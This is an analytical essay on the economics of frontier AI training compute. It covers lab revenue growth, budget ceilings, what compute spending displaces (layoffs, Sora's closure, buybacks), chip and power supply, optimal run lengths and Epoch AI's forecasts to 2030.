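The four companies' budgets do fit the idea that firms adjust research spending slowly. In the years the table covers since 2021, the largest one-year increase in research expense was Meta's 43 percent in 2022, and most increases were between 3 and 25 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year, which is much faster than even a research budget rising 43 percent a year.

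### How revenue raises a lab's budget

The budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much faster because their revenue has. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's had passed $47 billion by May 2026 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The figures are not fully comparable because, when customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives.

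OpenAI's spending on compute has kept pace with its revenue. Its compute spending in 2025 and its planned compute spending for 2026 are each about 1.3 times its annualized revenue in August of the same year. Investors have to cover the spending that exceeds revenue.

You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute makes the AI better still. Revenue also encourages investors to supply more money. Carey's fixed ceiling left out this loop, in which successful spending raises the ceiling.

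The loop keeps budgets rising quickly only while revenue rises quickly, and so far revenue growth has sped up. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about threefold in 2024 and more than fourfold in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

You and Bye consider two explanations. One is that the acceleration is temporary, caused by AI programming tools that became good enough for widespread use around the end of 2025. Similarly, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's annualized revenue grew more than tenfold, to $1 billion in 2023, but only threefold in 2024. On this view, annual growth in AI revenue will eventually slow to 100 percent, then to 50 percent, and finally to the 20 to 30 percent typical of mature technology companies.

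Alternatively, each improvement in AI might open a new market before the previous one is full. Programming tools might be followed by systems that can complete large projects or do many kinds of office work, each with its own period of rapid adoption. You and Bye therefore distinguish between growth from better models and growth from more people using existing ones. Adoption of existing models would slow after a few years, but better models could keep bringing in new revenue.

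Revenue growth shows some signs of slowing. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again, although You and Bye caution that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take this literally. Nolan's account of Anthropic's filing also describes slower growth in the third quarter.

If AI revenue keeps tripling every year, it will equal the present size of the world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this extrapolation, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast, to show that by then either revenue growth will have slowed or AI will have dramatically changed the whole economy.

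### Better algorithms and spending on compute

Better algorithms could weaken the loop by letting companies do the same work with fewer chips. Many commentators predicted this after the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Epoch AI argued soon afterward that algorithmic progress was more likely to increase spending on compute, for two reasons. It makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a better model. It also makes AI services cheaper, so customers can use them for work that people or other tools did before.

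Whether total spending rises depends on how readily customers switch to AI as it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is constant, then

spending on AI / spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1 − σ)

Suppose better algorithms cut the price of AI to a third. If σ is 2, spending on AI triples relative to other spending. If σ is 0.5, it falls by about 42 percent. If σ is 1, it stays the same because the larger quantity offsets the lower price.

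Epoch AI looked at past spending to judge which case applies. The compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance had fallen about threefold a year, yet spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold. This is strong evidence against the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending. It doesn't show that better algorithms caused the increase, because rising revenue and investors' enthusiasm could have raised spending anyway.

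The longer history of computing gives a reason for caution. Between 1959 and 2000, computers became vastly cheaper, and spending on computing infrastructure rose from a negligible share of US GDP to about 1 percent. That share fell after the dot-com crash in 2000, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that many markets had become saturated, just as most people have little use for a second phone.

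Epoch AI expects AI to be an exception to this pattern if it can replace human labor across much of the economy. US employers spend about 60 percent of GDP on labor, about 100 times what the country spent on computing hardware when Epoch AI made the comparison. If AI stays useful mainly for a limited set of tasks, demand could level off as it did for earlier computers, and better algorithms would then reduce spending.

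### How the choice of meaning affects the years left

The table applies the formula for a moving ceiling to each meaning of "constant". It assumes that the largest training run now costs a tenth of the company's budget and that this cost grows 3.5-fold a year.

| Meaning of "constant" | Yearly growth in the budget | Years until the run costs as much as the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in dollars | None | 1.8 |
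| Slow adjustment, at Alphabet's average rate since 2017 | 18% | 2.1 |
| Slow adjustment, at Meta's rate in 2022 | 43% | 2.6 |
| Constant share of revenue, for a lab whose revenue triples every year | 200% | 15 |

The only description that fits the large technology companies in general is that they adjust their research budgets slowly. Their budgets are clearly not constant in dollars, and Meta's share of revenue has changed too much for a constant share to describe all of them. But Crox's conclusion is better supported than the premise of constant budgets, because budget growth of 18 percent a year delays the limit by only about three months.

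Frontier labs' budgets have followed revenue and investors' expectations, so how many more years spending can keep rising depends mostly on how long revenue keeps growing. Suppose OpenAI's annualized revenue, now $40 billion, triples next year, doubles the year after, grows 50 percent in the third year, and grows 25 percent a year after that. If the cost of a training run starts at $500 million today and grows 3.5-fold a year, it would equal 17 percent of revenue after four years and exceed total revenue after six. If the cost grew only 2.3-fold a year, the average since GPT-3, it would equal about a tenth of revenue after six years.

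## What spending on training compute displaces

Crox expected firms to stop raising their spending on training before they reached the ceiling, because the money would have to come out of other research. To tell whether that has happened, one has to compare a firm's other spending with what it would otherwise have been:

displacement = other spending if training compute had not grown − actual other spending

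A fall in the share of a research budget spent on things other than training compute doesn't prove that compute displaced them. Suppose an invented firm, Fernway, keeps its research budget at $25 million but raises its spending on training compute from $1 million to $6 million. Its other research spending falls from $24 million to $19 million. A second invented firm, Marlow, starts with the same figures, doubles its research budget and raises its spending on training compute to $12 million. Its other research spending rises from $24 million to $38 million, although the share falls from 96% to 76% at both firms.

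| | Both firms before | Fernway after | Marlow after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| Training compute | $1 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Other research | $24 million | $19 million | $38 million |
| Share of budget for other research | 96% | 76% | 76% |

The share falls equally at both firms, but Fernway has cut its other research by $5 million and Marlow has added $14 million.

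Even Marlow's training compute may have displaced other research. If Marlow's budget would have doubled anyway because its sales had doubled, it could have spent $49 million on other research, so the training compute displaced $11 million. But if investors supplied the extra $25 million only because they wanted a stake in Marlow's AI models, its other research would have stayed at $24 million without that money. Fernway's cut is ambiguous too. If Fernway was about to close a failed $5 million project anyway, its training compute displaced nothing.

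Nobody can observe what a company's budget would have been if it had spent less on training compute. The best available evidence is what the company said when it cut something else, whether it had other reasons for the cut, and where the money, people or chips went afterward.

### Layoffs at the large technology companies

American technology companies cut close to 140,000 jobs in the first seven months of 2026, more than a third of all announced US layoffs, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026). Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft made nearly 50,000 of these cuts, about 6 percent of their combined workforce, according to a Financial Times analysis summarized in Digi.no's *Store jobbkutt i amerikanske tekselskaper til tross for KI-boom*. That total doesn't separate Amazon from the others or researchers from other staff. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales,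 2026) puts the number of workers affected by technology layoffs at 196,000 by late October.

In April 2026, Meta told employees that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, wrote that this would help "offset the other investments we're making", as quoted in OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reports that Meta wanted to offset its heavy spending on AI.

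Eliminating those 14,000 positions would pay for little of Meta's hardware, but it could offset a good part of the hardware's effect on profit. If each position cost $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, the savings would be $7 billion a year, or about 5 percent of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026. But the cost of equipment is deducted from profit over the years it is used. If it lasts six years, $7 billion covers a year's depreciation on $42 billion worth, nearly a third of what Meta plans to spend.

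Meta might have made some of these cuts anyway. It has eliminated roughly 33,000 positions since 2022, according to The Next Web's *Meta begins cutting 8,000 jobs this week*, and it blamed the earlier rounds on over-hiring during the pandemic, a drive for efficiency, and poor performance. *2026 Layoffs Tracker* (Abdullahi, 2026) also lists over-hiring and automation as possible causes of this year's layoffs across the industry. Layoffs caused by automation don't count as displacement by training spending, because a company that needs fewer programmers when AI writes its code would let them go even if that spending had not risen.

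The evidence that research suffered is even weaker. Meta's research expense had risen 31 percent the year before, and the total of 8,000 doesn't show how many of those people did research. Meta also moved about 7,000 employees into AI work, including a new division called Applied AI Engineering, according to EMARKETER's *Meta moves 7,000 workers into AI projects as mass layoffs hit headcount*. If some of them left other research projects, those projects lost staff without any change in Meta's total research expense, so company accounts can't show this kind of displacement.

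Google has relied on voluntary buyouts, paying employees who agree to leave. In November 2026 it extended the offer to Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland while its parent Alphabet looked for savings and heavy AI spending weighed on the share price (Mion, *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries*, 2026). The offer appears to exclude Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and Reuters could not establish how many people had accepted it (Kanchwala, *Tech Layoffs*). Google thus seems to be protecting the staff who develop and sell AI and looking for savings elsewhere. Microsoft has also expanded its buyouts (Sunil, *Google joins Microsoft in expanding employee buyouts as AI costs rise*, 2026).

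AI spending has therefore probably led some people to lose their jobs, and Meta more or less says so. But most of these companies' AI spending goes to building data centers, many of which will serve customers, so only part of the pressure to cut jobs comes from training.

### Compute and staff costs at AI companies

Companies that mainly develop AI already spend more on compute than on anything else. Epoch AI broke down the expenses of three of them, using IPO documents from MiniMax and Z.ai and press reports about Anthropic.

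| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | Included with staff | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is the least certain because its total comes from the company's projections in December 2025, and Epoch AI worked out the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin.

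OpenAI's costs look similar. They came to $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing (Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). OpenAI's reported cloud bill for the year, $16.3 billion, was also about half of its costs.

These figures imply a limit on how much a lab could gain from displacement. If Anthropic had dismissed all its staff in 2025, stopped serving customers and put all its money into research compute, it would have had 2.4 times as much. For MiniMax the factor is 2.2, and for Z.ai it is 1.7. Even a 2.4-fold increase would sustain growth of 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for training costs, for only about eight months, and a lab could make this shift only once.

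A lab could free up compute for its final training runs by giving up experiments. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about a tenth of the money spent on research compute, so OpenAI could in principle have made them ten times larger without spending more. A tenfold increase equals about 1.8 years of growth at 3.5-fold a year. But labs use experiments to find out which methods are worth a large run, so a lab that stopped them would get less for its money.

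Anthropic hasn't had to make such cuts. Sacra, a research site that covers private companies, reports from Anthropic's amended filing that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times compute and infrastructure expense, with an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent. That works out to costs of about $14.4 billion, excluding donations and stock-based pay. Compute made up 68 percent of those costs, close to the 70 percent in Epoch AI's figures for 2025. Anthropic's other costs rose from $2.9 billion in all of 2025 to about $4.6 billion in that single quarter. The two sources may treat stock-based pay differently, but that seems very unlikely to hide a cut.

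Part of the increase comes from Anthropic's high pay. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company's staff now cost more than $100,000 per person per month. Anthropic's third-quarter compute expense would still have paid nearly 33,000 people at that rate.

### OpenAI's decision to close Sora

A lab that runs short of chips is in Fernway's position even if it has plenty of money. Until new data centers open, it can add chips to a training run only by taking them from another use. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) writes that several frontier labs told him they feared they had bought too little compute, a few months after talk of an AI bubble had suggested they had bought too much.

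In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation service. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a significant amount of compute and that OpenAI wanted to focus its people and computers on fewer things. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute" would let it grow and innovate faster.

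Sora cost about $1 million a day to operate. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that would rent 14,000 to 28,000 H100s, or around 1 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A year's spending on Sora would have paid for about three-quarters of a $500 million training run.

OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. Its daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell by more than half, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Field (2026) writes in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that the service used a massive amount of compute without earning enough to justify it, and lagged behind competing models. OpenAI might well have closed it even with chips to spare. The company was not out of cash, since it raised another $10 billion from investors at about the same time.

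It's also doubtful that training displaced Sora. Before the announcement, OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's computing to running a new model, code-named Spud, for its coding and business products. If so, other products displaced Sora. Some research did suffer, because the Sora team had proposed training a new model, but OpenAI assigned the team to simulating the physical world for robotics instead.

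### Training models or serving customers

The choice between research and paying customers involves far more compute than Sora did. Research fell from about 70 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to half in 2025, but spending on research compute still rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion. At the 2024 share, research would have received about $11 billion of the $16 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. The $3 billion difference overstates what the additional customers took from research, because OpenAI would hardly have spent $16 billion without them.

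A lab that moves chips from serving customers to training loses the revenue those chips bring in. In 2025, Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in revenue from models that cost $2.7 billion to run, or about $1.67 for each dollar of compute. Moving all the chips that served customers to research would have increased its research compute by two-thirds but eliminated that revenue.

Epoch AI notes that a lab may not control the compute other companies use to sell access to its models, in which case it can't reassign that compute to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude models on their own services, which accounted for roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

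Anthropic has trained models partly with compute that its customers needed. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, its capacity fell behind demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. When Anthropic tightened its limits at busy times, OpenAI offered to double its own limits. Anthropic avoids some of this conflict by scheduling training around peak hours. Chips that customers need in the afternoon can train a model at night, when training displaces very little.

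Anthropic accepted these shortages because it was afraid of buying too much. Axios reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather lose customers for a while than pay for chips the company might not need, since a large enough mistake could bankrupt it. But by the third quarter Anthropic was paying for $5 billion of short-term compute, at well above its usual price, rather than ration the chips it had.

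### Buybacks and other uses of cash

A profitable company can also pay for compute with money it would have returned to shareholders. Alphabet, for example, bought back shares in 2025, but in June 2026 it arranged to sell new ones, partly to pay for AI infrastructure. It probably would not have done this without its data centers, so here AI spending has displaced payments to shareholders rather than research.

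The money companies could free by cutting shareholder payouts is limited as well. Alphabet's buybacks in 2025 and Microsoft's dividends and buybacks in fiscal 2026 total $89 billion. If the four largest hyperscalers raise their capital expenditure to $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, they will need about $270 billion more than in 2026. The $89 billion would cover about a third of that increase for one year.

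Anthropic is not cutting other spending to pay for its compute either. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

### Research outside the companies

Investors who put money into AI companies can't put the same money into something else. OpenAI's funding round in early 2026 raised more than $120 billion. Research elsewhere may have lost a lot of funding if those investors would otherwise have backed young companies in medicine or energy, since Brown, Fazzari and Petersen found that young high-tech firms do more research when they can raise more money by selling shares. It lost little if the investors would otherwise have bought government bonds or shares in established firms.

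We can't tell these cases apart using the total amount of venture funding, for the same reason we couldn't using Marlow's budget. One way to measure crowding out would be to compare young companies whose investors moved heavily into AI with others in the same field whose investors did not. If the two groups had followed similar paths before the boom, and the first group raised less money and did less research after it began, the difference would be an estimate of displacement.

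Universities compete with AI companies for people. Dubach argues in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (2026) that commercial chatbots have drawn talent and attention away from the use of AI in science. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2023, up from about 20 percent two decades earlier. He also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory longer and done more projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

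Hassabis was in a position to know what DeepMind gave up, so his remark is good evidence that commercial competition changed its research. The PhD figures are weaker evidence about recent spending, because most of the move to industry must have happened before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Dubach's best example also suggests that money for compute was not the obstacle. He estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took 128 of Google's chips about 11 days and cost around $1 million. That excludes earlier experiments and salaries, but even at ten times the cost, such a project would have been affordable alongside large training runs. Dubach himself concludes that the important question is who works on what. On this view, researchers and managers' attention are scarcer than compute, and a company can divert both without spending more on training.

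Researchers who rent chips pay more because of the labs' demand. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). After that rise, a university group with a fixed grant could buy about 23 percent fewer hours. The loss is probably greater, because rental prices normally fall as newer chips arrive. The price of a one-year H100 rental, for example, fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024.

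Even if the leading labs take a larger share of the world's AI compute, the amount left for everyone else can still grow. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the supply and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Within five years, they would hold about 80 percent of it. Everyone else's share would fall from 80 to about 20 percent, but they would still have roughly 50 times as much compute as before because the total would have grown 243-fold. If chip production could not grow nearly that fast, the labs' growth would instead reduce the compute available to everyone else.

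### Whether AI spending enlarges research

Some of the money spent on AI research would not otherwise have gone to research. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Eli Lilly, Pfizer and several other large drug companies each spent, according to a chart in R&D World. Those companies still fund their own research, so at least part of Anthropic's spending adds to the total.

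However, spending is an imperfect measure of how much research is done. If a lab hires a scientist away from a university at five times the salary, research spending rises but the number of scientists does not. Similarly, bidding up the rent on existing chips raises spending without adding chips. Higher rents and salaries encourage manufacturers to build more chips and students to enter the field, but both take time, so displacement is likely to be worst in the first years of a boom.

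AI also makes some other research cheaper. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of 200 million proteins, which scientists can look up for free instead of spending months in a laboratory. OpenAI's models have produced major proofs in mathematics, computer science and physics. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, has freed 0.7 percent of Google's total compute. At the end of 2025, that would have equaled about 35,000 H100s, more than could have been rented for what Sora cost to run each day.

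Dubach rejects the argument that chatbots pay for such work. He points out that Google's search business was already funding DeepMind before the chatbot race, and that companies are building data centers mainly to serve customers. This is a fair objection to the claim that science needed the commercial boom, but it applies less well to the proofs, which came from the kind of general-purpose model he describes as a distraction from science.

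The evidence suggests that AI spending has increased research overall, though unevenly. AI research has gained a great deal, and fields that can use its results have gained to some extent. Groups with fixed budgets that need the same chips or people have probably been worse off, and the rise in GPU prices is the most direct evidence of this.

### Whether reluctance has slowed the growth

Crox's argument holds only if companies must cut other work to pay for more training and are reluctant to do so. For total spending on compute, neither condition has been true to any great extent. Anthropic's other costs rose along with its compute, and OpenAI's investors covered a loss of more than $20 billion in 2025. When Meta, Google and OpenAI did cut other work, they did so quickly and publicly. Amodei was reluctant to buy too many chips because he was worried about future demand, not about other research.

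The most plausible case of displacement holding back a training run is GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less pretraining compute than its predecessor. A run of 10^27 operations would probably have taken about half of OpenAI's chips away from customers and experiments at the time. OpenAI might have made the same choice even with chips to spare, because reinforcement learning could deliver gains with less compute. Displacement did not slow the growth of OpenAI's total compute, which roughly quadrupled that year.

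## Limits that can bind before the money runs out

A budget ceiling gives only the latest date at which growth in training compute can end, because other limits can stop it sooner. After 2018, growth stalled long before companies ran out of money. A company can also run short of chips, electricity, training data or time, and its investors can decide to wait for results before they pay for more.

### Waiting for results

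Epoch AI expects investors to expand compute in rounds, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check each round's results before paying for the next (*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, 2025). Investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

Each round lasts at least as long as the lead time, which is the time from planning an AI model to releasing it. Larger investments have longer lead times because they depend on things that take longer to build.

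| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

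The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a range of four tenfold increases. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, a rough figure based on a handful of examples. Near the end of the same essay, Epoch AI refers to eight months instead and says that even four months is plausible.

Longer rounds lower the yearly growth rate even if investors stay just as ambitious. Suppose Fernway, the invented firm, increases its compute tenfold in every round and waits for the results before starting the next. Its compute grows 3.2-fold a year if a round takes two years, 2.2-fold if it takes three, and 1.8-fold if it takes four.

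Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035, an average growth of about 1.5-fold a year. This prediction covered a lab's whole stock of compute, but Epoch AI thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if labs gave training a larger share of the total.

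So far, the slowdown hasn't come. OpenAI plans to triple its compute spending in 2026, Anthropic tripled its own in half a year, and the four largest hyperscalers spent 84 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier.

Rounds of investment can overlap. Investors lent Anthropic's suppliers tens of billions of dollars before the revenue to repay them existed, and labs signed contracts covering several years of expansion at once. If Fernway starts a new three-year project every year, it opens a new data center every year. It can keep doing this as long as investors will fund the next project before seeing what the last one earns.

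Construction has also been quicker than Epoch AI assumed. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. In its 2025 lead-time essay, Epoch AI expected Hyperion, a very large Meta data center, to be completed in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, it expected Meta to complete Hyperion around the start of 2028.

A lab can avoid construction if another company has chips to spare. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center owned by the AI developer xAI, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates the price of the deal at up to $15 billion a year. That is 500 times the most a lab can spend on renting without a wait, according to Epoch AI's table.

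Some signs of longer lead times remain. The computing power of the largest single data center has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. But Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and then no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027. It expected a return to the trend soon afterward, so this looks like a pause. Spending is also an imperfect test of the prediction, since Axios points out that some of the hyperscalers' money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity. A delay in that capacity would slow growth in compute without showing up in this year's spending.

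### How long a run can last

A developer that wants a model ready by a certain date can start a long run now or a shorter one later. The later run has less time, but it can use better chips and better methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, a run of L years that ends on a fixed date delivers an amount of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress) proportional to

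L × g^(−L)

This is largest when

L = 1 / ln g

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year, which makes g about 4.05. The best length for a training run is then 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate in a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be any time from August 2025 to September 2029.

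Faster progress makes long training runs less attractive. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length for a run falls to less than six months.

A developer can train for longer than the limit but gains nothing by doing so. Under the formula, a twelve-month run uses 40 percent more chip time than an 8.6-month run and delivers about 6 percent less effective compute. A six-month run also delivers about 6 percent less than the 8.6-month run, but it uses 30 percent less chip time. Since chip time costs money, developers have good reason to stop lengthening their runs well before they reach nine months.

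Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers add chips faster. Growth in the cost of a run would also fall, from 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, so the money would last longer. Longer runs have supplied an average of a third of the growth in compute since 2018. If they still did, the drop in compute growth would be bigger, from 4.2-fold to 2.6-fold a year.

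To keep the old pace, developers would have to make up the missing factor of 1.4 each year with more chips, by building large sites faster or splitting a training run across several sites.

### The supply of chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports a sign of faster growth, which is that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

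The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown faster than quarterly sales. Epoch AI estimated earlier that the stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

This limit depends partly on money. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown about 70 percent a year, and a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing each year, so supply grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). If the largest hyperscalers raise their spending by only 37 percent in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, supply would only about double that year.

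More money would not raise the supply of AI chips quickly. Each chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory placed close to it, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. They could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they already use nearly all the memory and packaging, so growth in chip supply depends on new factories.

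Chip packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity, from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025.

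A lab's computing power can grow faster than the total supply of AI chips only if the lab takes a larger share of that supply. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all were running yet. About 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The table combines these totals with Epoch AI's median estimates of each lab's computing power.

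| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 6% | 8% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 4% | 5% |

The figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to quadruple again during the year and the world total to triple. That would raise OpenAI's share from 11 to about 15 percent.

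If world supply is the ceiling, the formula for a moving ceiling gives the time until a lab needs all of it. The next table starts from a 15 percent share of world supply at the end of 2026 and assumes that supply grows 2.5-fold a year. It also shows when the lab's share would reach 40 percent, the highest that Epoch AI, in a 2024 study, thought one lab had recently held.

| Yearly growth in the lab's compute | Lab reaches 40% | Lab needs everything |
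|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 2.1 years (early 2029) | 4.0 years (end of 2030) |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years (mid-2028) | 2.7 years (autumn 2029) |

Competition makes the limit tighter. By the same calculation, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have about a quarter of the world's supply at the end of 2026. If both kept growing fourfold a year, they would need the entire supply within three years. Long before that, they would have to outbid companies that hold long-term contracts or own their chips and want to use them.

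After that, a lab's compute can grow only as fast as the world's total compute. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

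A single training run has more room to grow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, estimates that a frontier run used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity while it lasted. If runs grow fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, one run would use a quarter of the total after 3.3 years.

### The 2024 forecast for 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024), the most thorough study of these physical limits, estimates the largest training run that power, chips, data and latency would each allow by 2030.

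Latency is the delay in moving and processing data. During training, each batch of examples passes through the model's layers in order, and then the model's parameters are updated. Each step takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain point, increasing their size further adds little to what the model learns.

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030, in FLOP | Main assumption |
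|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | One company can draw 2 to 45 gigawatts across several American sites |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | One company can train on 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Developers have 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens of text, images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Batches can grow along with the model |

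Epoch AI concluded that these limits together would probably still allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. A run of that size would have continued the fourfold yearly growth in training compute at the time. Power seemed likely to run short first, followed by chips.

The assumption about power now looks too cautious. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. It assumed that the largest company would have a third of that and could use 80 percent of its share, or 8 gigawatts, for one training run. But OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If it meets that forecast, it will have more power in 2027 than Epoch AI expected the largest company to have for a single run in 2030.

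Chip supply has grown about as expected. The study assumed that production would rise 30 to 100 percent a year and that chips would become 44 percent faster each year, so total computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. It has recently grown 2.5-fold a year.

The study's assumption about how much of the supply one run could use was too high. Its central figure was 26 percent of the world's AI chips, based on one lab holding about a third of them and using most of those for training. OpenAI had 11 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later found that AI power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. A lab that has 12 percent of the chips and trains on a third of them uses 4 percent of the world's supply. At that share, the study's median estimate of the largest run that chip supply would allow falls from 9 × 10^29 to about 1.4 ×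 10^29 FLOP, slightly below the run described as feasible in the study. A lab could exceed this by pausing other work.

Data may be less of a problem than the study's lower figure suggests, because that figure leaves out data that AI models generate. Labs now use a lot of this data in reinforcement learning, and *AI in 2030* argues that it could let compute keep growing even if the supply of human writing grows much more slowly.

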